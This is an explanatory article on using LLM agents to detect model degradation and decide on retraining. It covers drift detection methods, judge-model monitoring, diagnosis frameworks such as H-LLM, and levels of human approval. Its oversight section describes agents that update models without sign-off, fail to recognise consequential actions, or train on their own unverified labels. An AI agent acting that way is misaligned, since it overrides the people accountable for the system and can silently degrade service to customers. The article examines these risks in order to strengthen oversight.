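# Letting LLM agents decide when a deployed model is retrained or fine-tuned: methods, failures and human oversight

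## What it means to let an agent decide on a model update

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples collected up to some date, but once deployed (put into service), it works on data from after that date. The new data come to differ from the old as customers change how they write, a company launches a product or a regulator redefines a category. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. It often causes degradation, a fall in how well the model does its job. Somebody then has to notice, find the cause and decide whether to retrain the model. People have mostly done this by hand or left it to simple automatic rules. Since at least 2024, researchers have also been giving parts of the job to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that read and write text and computer code.

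### Why a model gets worse after release

An early attempt to measure the decline dates from 2022. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, took four standard kinds of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, and 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training on one year of data up to a random date and then testing on data from some number of days later. Their yardstick was a ratio:

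E(d) = error d days after training ÷ error at the time of training

The error here is the mean squared error, and a value of 2 means it has doubled. The model got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

That figure counts the pairs that degraded but does not measure how badly. The study tested only models that predict a number, with no text classifiers or LLMs. The team also left out datasets with abrupt changes, so the models degraded even without them. Degradation depended on the model as well as the data. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model remained stable throughout. Vela and colleagues concluded that data drift alone cannot explain a failure and should not be enough to trigger retraining.

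Later work found gradual decline in a different field, biomedical hypothesis generation. In *Dyport*, a 2024 benchmark for programs that generate these hypotheses, every model trained on data up to 2015 lost predictive performance from 2016 to 2022.

### Three kinds of shift, and a bank's complaints

At a hypothetical bank, a text classifier sorts each written customer complaint into one of 30 types, such as disputed card payments or mortgage fees, and the complaint goes to the team that handles that type. A caseworker confirms or corrects the type when closing the case, usually some weeks later. These human-checked types are the labels, the correct answers the bank can score its classifier against. Engineers call them delayed labels because they arrive so long after the predictions.

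*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) defines the main kinds of shift in terms of probabilities at the time of training, P₀, and probabilities now, P₁. For complaints, x is the text, y is the correct type, and P(y|x) is the probability that type y is correct given text x.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, so P₀(x) ≠ P₁(x) while P₀(y|x) = P₁(y|x). Suppose the bank's customers start drafting their complaints with a chatbot. The texts grow longer and more formal, but the correct label for a disputed card payment stays the same. Something like this has already happened in the United States. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 consumer complaints and estimated that roughly 18% of financial complaint text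 was LLM-assisted by late 2024.

In label shift, the proportion of complaints in each category changes, but the complaints within each category read the same as before: P₀(y) ≠ P₁(y), but P₀(x|y) = P₁(x|y). For example, a faulty app update could triple the number of complaints about failed payments. The mix of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also changed. Credit or consumer reporting made up 44% of them in 2019, according to regreport.info's *Credit, consumer reporting led complaints in 2019, up 23% from previous year* (2020), and 88% of some 6.6 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Real shifts seldom change only the mix, though. The bureau also reports that credit-repair businesses and others misuse its complaint process, so the wording within that category has probably changed too.

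Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input, written P₀(y|x) ≠ P₁(y|x). For example, the bank decides to file payments made to scammers under "payments" instead of "fraud", so the same text now has a different correct type. The CFPB did this on a large scale in 2017, when it cut the product options on its complaint form from 12 to 9 and moved the sub-products of "Consumer loan" elsewhere, according to its *Summary of product and sub-product changes*. Another list of options, the CFPB's *Consumer complaint form product and issue options* (2023), took effect on 24 August 2023. Old records keep their old categories for data integrity, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Database*. This policy is sensible for an archive, but a classifier trained on the whole download learns from several filing schemes at once.

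The formulas for label shift and concept drift make the two look more distinct than they are. Suppose the phrase "money missing from my account" appears in the same share of fraud complaints as of failed-payment complaints, and fraud complaints are twice as common. Fraud is then the better guess for a complaint with that phrase, with probability 2/3. If failed-payment complaints triple while fraud complaints stay constant, failed payment becomes the better guess, with probability 3/5. The best label for this ambiguous text has changed even though the definitions of the categories have not.

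Concept drift is especially hard to detect when labels are delayed. A classifier computes its answer from the text alone, so if only the right answers change, the incoming texts and the predictions look the same as before. The bank can't see the problem in its data until the caseworkers' labels arrive. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found only two that monitor concept drift.

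If the bank used an LLM as its classifier, even more things could change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the documents the system retrieves, its tools, user feedback and the model itself, whose behaviour may change with an update.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and the update agent

Retraining means training a model from scratch, or from its base model, on an updated dataset. The bank might add the latest checked complaints to two years of earlier ones and train on the full set. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the existing model on a smaller, targeted dataset, perhaps a few hundred checked complaints of a type it keeps getting wrong. Fine-tuning usually costs less, but the new examples can overwrite what the model learned before, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

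Both are hard to automate. Vela and colleagues list three minimum requirements: a trigger, a robust mechanism for retraining, and constant access to recent correct answers. The bank doesn't meet the third because its labels arrive late. Vela and colleagues add that training may not converge and that results can depend on the random seed. They also note that high-risk industries such as healthcare have preferred to avoid automated retraining. An update can also do harm. Rauba and colleagues describe a sensor fault that scrambles 80% of the labels in one batch of data; a model retrained on that batch ends up worse than one left alone.

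An LLM agent could make these choices, though the word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which centers on the LLM directing its own process and use of tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent more mechanically, as a model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A tool is a function that the LLM can call. An update agent at the bank might have separate tools for searching the complaint records, starting a training job, running tests and switching the live classifier to a new version.

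The classifier sorts complaints, and the agent's LLM inspects the classifier and may change it. The LLM's own weights do not change.

The work follows a fairly fixed order. A person or a program detects that the classifier has got worse, finds out why, and decides whether a repair is worth making. The next step is to gather data and train a candidate, a new model that has not yet replaced the old one. The candidate has to pass its tests, and a person may have to approve it, before it goes into service. If it then performs poorly, the bank can roll back, which means restoring the previous model. Naveed and colleagues found that software mostly handles detection and alerts, that people still do much of the investigating, and that retraining is sometimes fully and sometimes only partly automatic. An agent could therefore help most in the middle of the sequence, where someone has to read the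 evidence and choose. However, there is little evidence that even the existing tools work. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production.

### A schedule, a threshold or a judgement

Suppose the bank starts labeling scam complaints "payments" instead of "fraud" on 1 March. If it retrains the model on a fixed quarterly schedule, it won't do so until April. Most scam complaints in the training records will still be labeled "fraud" then, so the new model will mostly learn the old rule again.

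A threshold rule might retrain the model whenever accuracy on checked complaints falls below 90%. Unlike a calendar schedule, it responds to events, but the labels take weeks to arrive, and a change confined to one complaint type may never pull the average below 90%. When the rule does trigger retraining, it starts the same training job on the same muddled records. The bank could avoid the wait by setting the threshold on changes in the incoming text instead. That rule would miss this case, and it would trigger retraining when customers started using chatbots, whether or not accuracy had fallen.

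An agent could look at the first few corrected complaints, see that nearly all the errors involve the same two complaint types, and find the memo announcing the new policy. It could then recommend relabelling the old scam complaints before any training starts. The appeal of this approach, which Rauba and colleagues call self-healing machine learning, is that the choice of repair depends on the reason for the failure. The agent still has to wait for labels, but it may need fewer of them if it can access the memo. However, the bank loses predictability. Engineers can read a threshold rule and know in advance what it will do, whereas an agent may blame the errors on a plausible but unrelated memo, or make a different recommendation when run again on the same evidence.

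Published designs often mix rules and judgement. In *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026), a proposal for managing mobile networks, a large model monitors smaller AI agents and responds to drift in a fixed order. It first recalibrates how inputs are scaled, then fine-tunes on recent data, then swaps in another registered model, and finally falls back on a rule-based safety policy. This order is a rule that an operator can check beforehand. The design has run only in emulation, and the paper leaves the choice of drift test, threshold and time window to a later deployment study. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) goes further, but only with an illustrative example and no measured results. In the example, a retail forecasting agent starts on a small share of transactions, tracks seasonal drift once live, and triggers retraining or a return to an earlier version when stability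 declines.

### How much to hand over

A bank can use an agent's diagnosis without letting the agent act on it. Most arrangements in use or under discussion fit one of four degrees of delegation.

| Degree | What the agent does about the classifier | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Points out that two types have become confused and shows examples | Finding the cause, choosing the repair and carrying it out |
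| Proposes | Recommends a repair, with its reasons and the data it would use | Accepting, changing or ignoring the advice, and carrying out the repair |
| Acts after approval | Trains and tests a candidate, and installs it once a named person agrees | Approving or refusing |
| Acts alone | Trains, tests and installs the candidate | Finding out afterwards, if at all |

Scales of this sort are much older than LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and holds that more autonomy calls for stricter controls. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists all ten. At level 3 the computer suggests an action that the human need not follow, at level 5 it acts if the human approves, at level 6 it chooses an action and tells the human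 in time to stop it, and at level 7 it does the whole job and then informs the human. For model updates, level 6 belongs with acting alone, because the new classifier goes live even if the engineer is on holiday.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base a newer scale on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their central argument is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step or let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow task. They consider the approver's role best suited to work with many low-stakes decisions, where a wrong one does little harm, and replacing a bank's classifier is not obviously work of that kind.

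How much the agent decides alone can also differ from step to step. The bank might let it search records and train candidate models alone but require approval before anything reaches customers. Enforcing that limit through the agent's permissions is more reliable than stating it in the agent's instructions. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may fail to recognise which actions are consequential. If the agent has no access to the live system, such an error cannot lead it to change that system without approval.

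Handing over the decision brings three risks for oversight. The first is silent regression, where the new model gets wrong a case that the old one handled correctly, and no test or alarm shows it. If a candidate model halves the accuracy on a type that makes up 0.3% of complaints, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.15 percentage points, and a small gain elsewhere hides the loss. The second is unverified data. When checked labels are weeks away, an agent that needs recent examples may label them itself or reuse the classifier's predictions, and so train the new model on the old one's mistakes. The third is missing sign-off, where no named person with the authority to refuse has approved the update. This happens when the agent acts alone, and it can also happen in effect when someone approves every request unread. Feng and colleagues warn of such rubber-stamping, and Tsamados and colleagues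 observe that operators trust a system more the longer it has performed well, so a bank's approver may be paying least attention after a long run of good updates.

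## Detecting that a deployed model has got worse

The most direct sign that the bank's classifier has got worse is a rise in its error rate on complaints that people have checked. If those checks come late, the bank can estimate the error rate from other evidence. It can also watch for changes in the complaint types the classifier assigns, or in the text of the complaints. Changes in the text are visible the day they happen, but they are the weakest evidence that the classifier has got worse.

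### Counting mistakes on checked complaints

Suppose people check 200 recent complaints, chosen at random, and find that the classifier got 20 of them wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%, so whether an alarm set at 9% goes off would depend largely on which complaints happened to be chosen.

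The choice of which complaints people check also affects the error estimate. If the bank counts only closed cases, simple complaints will be overrepresented because they close sooner, and the estimate will probably be too low. Naveed and colleagues add that some production labels never arrive, and that corrective action removes others.

A detector called ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, separates real changes from luck in a stream of results. At the bank, each result would be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. ADWIN keeps the recent results in a window and adjusts the window's length as it goes. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) sets out the steps:

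1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point, and compare the average error of the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold ε at any split, raise an alarm and discard the older part.
4. Repeat the check on what remains, then wait for the next result.

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a survey of such detectors, give the threshold as:

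ε = √( ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ 2m )

Here n is the number of results in the window, and δ is a confidence parameter; a smaller δ makes false alarms rarer. In the original algorithm, m is 1 ÷ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁), which is half the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, n₀ and n₁. Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean itself.

Suppose a window holds 2,000 checked complaints, with 8% errors in the older 1,500 and 22% in the newer 500. With δ at 0.05, m is 375 and the threshold ε is 0.126. The averages differ by 0.14, so ADWIN drops the older 1,500 complaints and uses the average of the remaining 500 as its new estimate of the error. If the error had risen only to 15%, ADWIN would not have detected the change yet. The threshold falls as labels accumulate, reaching 0.052 with 5,000 complaints on each side, but a small bank may never check that many.

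Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 detectors on six synthetic data streams and two real ones, and none was best on all of them. FTDD, which applies Fisher's exact test to recent and older errors, did best in its family of detectors on abrupt synthetic changes and worst on the real streams of electricity prices and network traffic. Their test procedure supplies the correct label right after each prediction, whereas the bank gets the label weeks later, and any delay in the detector adds to that wait.

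### Estimating the error without current labels

Importance weighting, one of the methods described in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), estimates a model's current error from old checked cases, giving more weight to kinds of case that have become more common and less to those that have become rarer. Suppose a bank's complaint classifier used to get 12% of short complaints wrong and 6% of long ones. Customers then start drafting with chatbots, and the share of long complaints rises from 30% to 60%. The bank counts each old long complaint twice (60/30) and each old short one 4/7 times (40/70), so its estimate of the overall error rate falls from 10.2% to 8.4%.

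Other methods rely on the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two of them. Difference of confidence treats a fall in average confidence as an equal fall in accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a minimum confidence and counts every case below it as wrong.

These methods usually assume that the right answer for a given text has not changed. That assumption fails when the bank moves scam payments from "fraud" to "payments". The old labels still follow the old rule, and the classifier is just as confident as before, so neither reweighting nor checking confidence would reveal the new mistakes.

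The bank can also get labels early from a judge model, an LLM that reads each complaint and assigns a type itself. The bank then counts a mistake wherever the classifier and the judge disagree. If the judge's instructions include the new policy, it may catch errors that the classifier's confidence cannot reveal. The judge also makes mistakes, so people still have to check some of its work.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

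*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many machine-made labels with a few human ones. The machine labels give a first estimate, and the human labels measure how far off it is.

Suppose a judge finds an 8% error rate on 10,000 complaints. On 200 other complaints, which people have also checked, the judge finds 7% where the people find 10%. The judge is therefore missing three percentage points on the checked sample, and the bank adds them back:

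corrected error = 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%

The 10,000 complaints add very little uncertainty, since the standard error of the 8% is only 0.27 percentage points. The correction is much less certain. Among the 200 complaints, people found 20 mistakes and the judge found 14. Suppose 12 mistakes appear in both sets. The judge then missed eight real mistakes and reported two that were not mistakes, and the three-point correction comes entirely from those ten complaints. Its standard error is √((0.05 − 0.03²) ÷ 200), or about 1.57 percentage points.

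The two sources together give a standard error of 1.59 points, and the 200 human-checked complaints account for 97% of the variance. If the judge labeled a million complaints instead of 10,000, the standard error would fall only to 1.57. If people checked 800 instead of 200, it would fall to about 0.8.

The judge still helps, since the human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.1 points. But whether it helps depends on how often the judge and the people find the same mistakes. If only five of the mistakes matched, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the bank would do better to use the human labels alone.

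Zhang and colleagues deal with this by giving the judge a weight, η:

corrected error = η × (judge's error on unchecked cases) + (people's error on checked cases) − η × (judge's error on checked cases)

The example above uses a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The adaptive version sets the weight according to how closely the judge's results tracked the human ones in earlier data. It must exclude the current batch, because including it could bias the estimate. With an inaccurate predictor, the fixed-weight version could do worse than human labels alone, while the adaptive version did about as well as those labels.

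### The false-alarm guarantee and the experiments

The bank would use the corrected estimates to run an alarm. Before release, the method calculates an upper bound on the model's normal error. After release, it keeps updating a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the operator chose.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the true average never exceeds the normal error by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit set in advance. The limit covers the whole monitoring period, so daily checks do not push the probability above it. This guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but it requires the human-checked cases to be a random sample of current ones. The bank's closed cases are not such a sample, so the bank would have to pull random complaints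 as they arrive and have people check them straight away.

In the main experiments, the limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole run was 25%. A bank would probably want a lower limit, and would have to wait longer for real alarms. In repeated runs of a question-answering task without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

The experiments supplied one human label and 15 unlabeled cases at each time step. When an image classifier was given increasingly noisy pictures, its true error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 760, and a method using only the human labels did so at around step 800. A method using no human labels raised no alarm during the test.

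The researchers also monitored a small LLM that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with the combined method and around step 530 with human labels alone. With the adaptive weight, the average alarm came earlier with the strongest judge tested, GPT-4.1 (step 450), than with the weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (step 509).

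The judge therefore saved about 30 to 40 of the 200 to 250 human labels that the human-only method needed to raise an alarm in each of these comparisons, counting from when the error passed the limit. This saving is worthwhile if experts do the labeling, but the alarm still came well after the error had passed the limit.

A long period of low error would delay the alarm further, because the alarm depends on the average error since monitoring began. If the bank's classifier runs at 8% error for a year and then jumps to 12%, the average takes four months to reach 9%. Restarting the average each quarter would help, but each restart would add a chance of a false alarm.

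### When the judge shares the model's blind spots

If nobody gives the judge the bank's new policy, it will probably label scam payments "fraud", just as the classifier does. Because the two labels agree, the bank counts no mistake. More machine labels won't fix this, because the judge makes the same error every time. Human labels correct for it on average, but if scams make up 1% of complaints, a sample of 200 will contain only about two.

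Zhang and colleagues also tried the extreme case, in which a model monitors itself, by using the deployed image classifier's own answers as the machine labels. Counting mistakes would always give zero, because the answers would be compared with themselves, so they used a loss based on the classifier's confidence instead. The alarm came at around step 760, compared with 790 using human labels alone. Confidence was useful for detecting errors on noisy pictures, but it would give no information about a change in the bank's filing rules.

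LLM judges are already common in monitoring products, especially for systems that generate text, where there is often no single right answer to compare against. There is little published evidence of how well they work. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 33 of the 50 sources on generative AI are websites for monitoring tools. The reviewers found that few studies have tested how closely LLM judges agree with users and experts. They recommend comparing LLM and human judgments across different models, subjects and periods, and reporting both missed failures and false alarms.

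### Watching the outputs and the inputs

Even without labels, the bank can track the share of complaints that the classifier assigns to each type. If the share classified as fraud doubles in a week, fraud may really have risen, or the classifier may have started to mistake other complaints for fraud. The shares alone can't show which happened, but they narrow the search to one type of complaint, which someone can then read.

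Changes in the inputs are an even less direct sign of the error rate. A common way to detect them is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a number, such as the length of a complaint in words. The bank takes 500 complaints from the training period and 500 from this week. For every possible length, it calculates the share of complaints in each sample that are that length or shorter. The test's distance is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the old complaints have at most 150 words, against 45% of the new ones, and no other length gives a wider gap, the distance is 0.15.

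The bank compares this distance with a threshold. Khan and Sadaoui give one for two samples of equal size n:

threshold = √( −ln(α) ÷ n )

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With α at 0.05 and n at 500, the threshold is 0.077. The distance of 0.15 is well above it, so the test reports a shift.

The shift is real, but the model may not have got worse. In the chatbot example, the test would have raised an alarm when complaints grew longer, even though the estimated error fell from 10.2% to 8.4% because the classifier was better at long complaints. The test would also have missed the new rule for scam payments.

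### False alarms

Even a well-calibrated drift test raises false alarms if it runs often enough. At a significance level of 0.05, a daily test of one feature averages 1.5 false alarms every 30 days, and most monitoring systems test many features.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, used records from the Adult Income dataset, which have 14 features, to count false alarms from five detectors over 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. The population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring, performed worst. It sorts values into bins, ten in this case, and compares the share of records in each bin with the share in the original data. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on 1.6 and with 250 on 0.4. PSI raised so many false alarms at 50 records a day because ten bins then hold about five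 records each, and counts that small commonly vary by two or three by chance.

At every batch size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on an average of fewer than one day in 30. Even with a single feature, α = 0.05 would lead one to expect 1.5 days, so other datasets may well produce more alarms. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many are run, cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed tables show identical counts with and without it.

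A detector that raises few false alarms can also miss real changes. Singh also shifted the ages in the data by five to 20 years. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all the features together, had few false alarms but almost never detected the shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it on up to 90% of days.

Companies rely heavily on these indirect signals. Naveed and colleagues found that shifts in inputs and predictions are among the things monitoring systems track most often, along with safety and operational measures such as speed and cost. People choose what to measure and help set the thresholds, but engineers still complain of false and badly prioritised alerts, and some start to ignore them. A bank that retrained after every alert would also pay for updates it did not need.

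Fifteen of the sources in the review report missing or late labels as a problem, but only eight offer a remedy. Naveed and colleagues recommend sampling both cases that triggered an alarm and cases that did not, then comparing them with the correct labels once these arrive. The cases without alarms matter because a record of alarms omits the failures that never triggered one. After a few months, the bank would know roughly how often an alarm about complaint length coincides with a real rise in errors.

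### Groups too small to move the average

Errors on a type that makes up 0.3% of complaints barely change the overall error rate, and a random sample of 200 complaints has a 55% chance of containing none of that type. To measure an error rate of around 10% to within five percentage points, the bank needs roughly 140 checked complaints of that type. It would have to sample nearly 47,000 complaints at random to find that many.

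The bank can instead check a fixed number of complaints from each type, which means about 4,200 complaints for 30 types. To estimate the overall error rate, it then has to weight each type's results by the size of that type. It also has to sample by predicted type, because it does not yet know the correct one. If the classifier files all the mortgage-fee complaints under "loans", they will appear only in the "loans" sample, in proportion to their share of the complaints filed there.

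Testing every type separately creates more false alarms. Thirty weekly tests at α = 0.05 give an average of 1.5 false alarms a week when nothing is wrong, and a stricter α makes real problems harder to detect, especially in the types with the fewest cases. The PSI would be useless for a type with only 50 complaints a day. The bank could pool several weeks of data for rare types, or reserve extra human checks for those where a mistake does the most harm, such as complaints with a legal deadline. Few organisations seem to do this. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring of subgroups receives much less attention than simple thresholds or comparisons of whole distributions.

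### What LLM agents add

An LLM agent could do some of the reading that follows an alarm. Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Engineering for Agents*, built CAMA (Cognitive Architecture for Monitoring Agent) for this purpose. Conventional software calculates the drift scores and the SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. The LLM then turns these numbers into a report for a human operator.

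CAMA works in three steps. "Refactor" uses ordinary code rather than an LLM to collect each feature's description, type, range and monitoring results in a fixed format. In "Break Down", the LLM analyses each feature separately. In one example from a loan model, the borrower's age shows no significant drift but has fallen from third to fifth place in importance, and the LLM recommends investigating the change. "Compile" combines these analyses into a single report. CAMA also stores the training data, the model, the dataset's description and earlier reports for the LLM to use.

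The researchers tested the reports on three synthetic datasets about loans, eligibility and chronic illness. GPT-4o generated the datasets, wrote 39 multiple-choice questions for each, and then tried to answer them from the reports alone. When CAMA used Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o answered 92.3% of the questions correctly from CAMA's reports. The next best methods, two ways of prompting the same model to reason or to revise its work, reached 59.0%.

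Most of that gap came from missing information. GPT-4o never answered "I don't know" when given CAMA's reports, but did so for 35.9% of the questions when given the reports from step-by-step prompting. By subtraction, it answered about 8% of the questions wrongly with CAMA's reports and about 5% with those from step-by-step prompting. CAMA's reports were therefore far more complete, but there is no sign that they were less misleading. The study does not test whether reading them helps an operator make better decisions.

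The conventional code mattered most. On the loan data, with a smaller Llama model, the full system scored 88.3%, compared with 20.5% without Refactor, 23.1% without Break Down and 69.2% without Compile. To get useful reports from an LLM, a team should probably focus on organising the monitoring data before passing them to the LLM. Newer LLMs are much stronger than the ones in this test and may need less of this preparation.

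Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane (2026) tested detection and repair together in *Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service*. In their design, an LLM coordinates separate agents for tasks such as cleaning data, training models and watching for drift. They simulated sensor data, trained a model to recognise faults, and changed the inputs from the fourth monitoring window onward. The table gives the results. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults that the model finds.

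| Method | Detection delay (windows) | Recovery time (windows) | F1 after drift | F1 after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual pipeline | 4 | 3 | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| Automated model selection | 3 | 3 | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| One LLM agent | 0 | 2 | 0.480 | 0.676 |
| Several LLM agents | 0 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.667 |

No method raised a false alarm. The agents detected the drift immediately, and the multi-agent system recovered in one window, compared with three for the manual pipeline. However, the multi-agent system's final F1 of 0.667 was slightly below the manual pipeline's 0.681 and the single agent's 0.676. The manual pipeline's F1 was the same before and after its repair. Taken at face value, this means the drift did little damage to the manual pipeline's model, while the agents quickly fixed models that had been damaged much more.

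The comparison with manual work is weak. On a separate task in the same study, the manual pipeline ran in 0.04 seconds and the multi-agent system in 0.26. No person can examine data in 0.04 seconds, and an LLM could hardly respond to a single request in 0.26. The manual delay of four windows therefore looks scripted rather than measured from an engineer's work. The experiment also used only one random seed on a local prototype. The simulated drift changed only the inputs, and software can detect that kind of shift without waiting for labels.

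## Finding the cause and choosing between retraining, fine-tuning and other repairs

After an alarm, someone has to find the cause, because a repair that fixes one problem can make another worse. Suppose a bug in the bank's new caseworker screen resets every complaint to the first type on the list, "account opening", unless the caseworker changes it. For a week, 80% of closed cases carry that label whatever the customer wrote. The classifier has not changed and still gets 90% of complaints right, but its predictions now match the recorded labels only about 20% of the time, so its measured error rises from 10% to roughly 80%.

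A rule that retrains the model on the latest batch would make the model much worse here. "Account opening" is the most probable label for almost any text in that batch, so the new model would learn to predict it almost every time. If 3% of complaints are actually about opening accounts, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 3%.

Rauba and colleagues make the same point with their sensor fault, which is an illustration and not one of their experiments. They also write out the assumption behind any rule that retrains automatically:

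expected error of the new model < expected error of the current model

Both errors refer to current data. The rule never checks whether this is true, and when the batch is bad it may be false.

The harm depends on the kind of corruption. If the bug had instead replaced 80% of the labels with types picked at random from the 30, the correct type would still appear on 22.7% of complaints of a given kind, and each wrong type on only 2.7%. A model trained on enough of these records could still learn the right answers. The harm also depends on how much good data surrounds the bad. One faulty week makes up about 1% of two years of records, so a model retrained on all of them would probably be about as good as the old one. The bank would have paid for retraining without fixing the screen, which would still be producing bad labels.

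### A diagnosis between the alarm and the repair

Self-healing machine learning, the framework that Rauba and colleagues proposed, has four components:

1. Monitoring takes the data so far and returns a number from 0 to 1, the likelihood that the model has degraded.
2. Diagnosis takes the data and any background information, and gives each possible cause z a probability, ζ(z).
3. Adaptation is a policy, π, that turns the diagnosis into probabilities for different repairs. The system draws several repairs from it.
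4. Testing estimates the model's error after each of these repairs, and the system installs the one with the lowest error.

In the paper's example, a model that predicts diabetes gets a degradation score of 0.95. The diagnosis assigns 95% to bad data, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). The policy proposes two repairs. One deletes impossible records, such as ages above 200, and retrains the model; the other adds combinations of variables. The first repair does better in testing, so the system installs it. A plain retraining rule fits the same scheme, with a policy that always picks the same repair regardless of the diagnosis.

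Rauba and colleagues measure how certain a diagnosis is by its entropy:

H(ζ) = −Σ ζ(z) ln ζ(z)

Entropy is zero when one cause has all the probability, and highest when every cause is equally likely. For the diabetes model it is 0.23, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely causes.

They then prove that if the policy first draws a cause and then a repair for that cause, the best diagnosis has zero entropy, meaning that it assigns all the probability to one cause. The expected error is then an average of the errors for each cause, weighted by the diagnosis's probabilities, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of those errors. Suppose that repairs for a new filing rule would leave the bank with 8% error, and repairs for a software fault with 12%. A diagnosis that assigns 60% to the filing rule and 40% to the software fault gives an expected error of 9.6%, whereas full confidence in the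 filing rule gives 8%.

This does not mean that an agent should aim for certainty, because a fully confident wrong diagnosis also has zero entropy. "Best" here means whatever leads to the lowest error, which nobody knows in advance. The proof also leaves out testing. If the system can try several repairs and keep the best, some doubt is useful. For example, if it gives the software fault a probability of 30% and draws five repairs independently, it has an 83% chance of trying at least one that suits the fault, while a system that was certain about the filing rule would never try one.

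### How H-LLM works

Rauba and colleagues built H-LLM on this framework, with GPT-4 as its language model. H-LLM starts when a conventional detector raises an alarm based on the error rate, so it needs labels. Ordinary code then summarises the data from before and after the change, giving the mean, spread and percentiles of each variable and the deployed model's accuracy within ten ranges of each one. GPT-4 reads this summary as text, together with any known context, and lists possible causes with its evidence and confidence. In further calls, H-LLM prompts GPT-4 to reconsider its answer.

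GPT-4 then proposes three kinds of repair: general advice, deleting a group of records that look corrupted, and training a separate model for one group. The general advice, such as adding a variable for the season, was often impossible to carry out in the experiments. H-LLM tests the other repairs on the labeled data that arrived between the change and its detection (the "backtesting window") and keeps the current model if no repair beats it. This makes it less vulnerable to false alarms than a rule that retrains every time. The process takes 20 to 40 seconds.

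The paper's appendix prints some of GPT-4's answers. In one, GPT-4 pointed out that insulin and physical activity had negative values, which is impossible, and gave this finding a confidence of 10 out of 10. In another case, the average age had moved only from 49.7 to 49.9 and the other seven variables had changed about as little, but its answer was still "extremely confident" about all eight as possible causes. When asked to divide 100% among them, it gave each 12.5%, which did not show which cause was more likely.

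The prompts probably contributed to this, because they present the model's degradation as a fact and include an instruction to "avoid being uncertain". A bank using such a system would do better to ask GPT-4 for the probabilities than to rely on the adjectives.

### What the experiments showed

The main experiment simulated 100,000 patients, using a formula that linked eight measurements to diabetes. It then simulated another 100,000 with a different formula and corrupted some of their values by multiplying them by a constant. The table gives the accuracy on the second group when three of the eight measurements contained corrupted values.

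| Method | 1% of values corrupted | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Retraining on the latest batch | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Retraining on a window of recent batches | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| H-LLM | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

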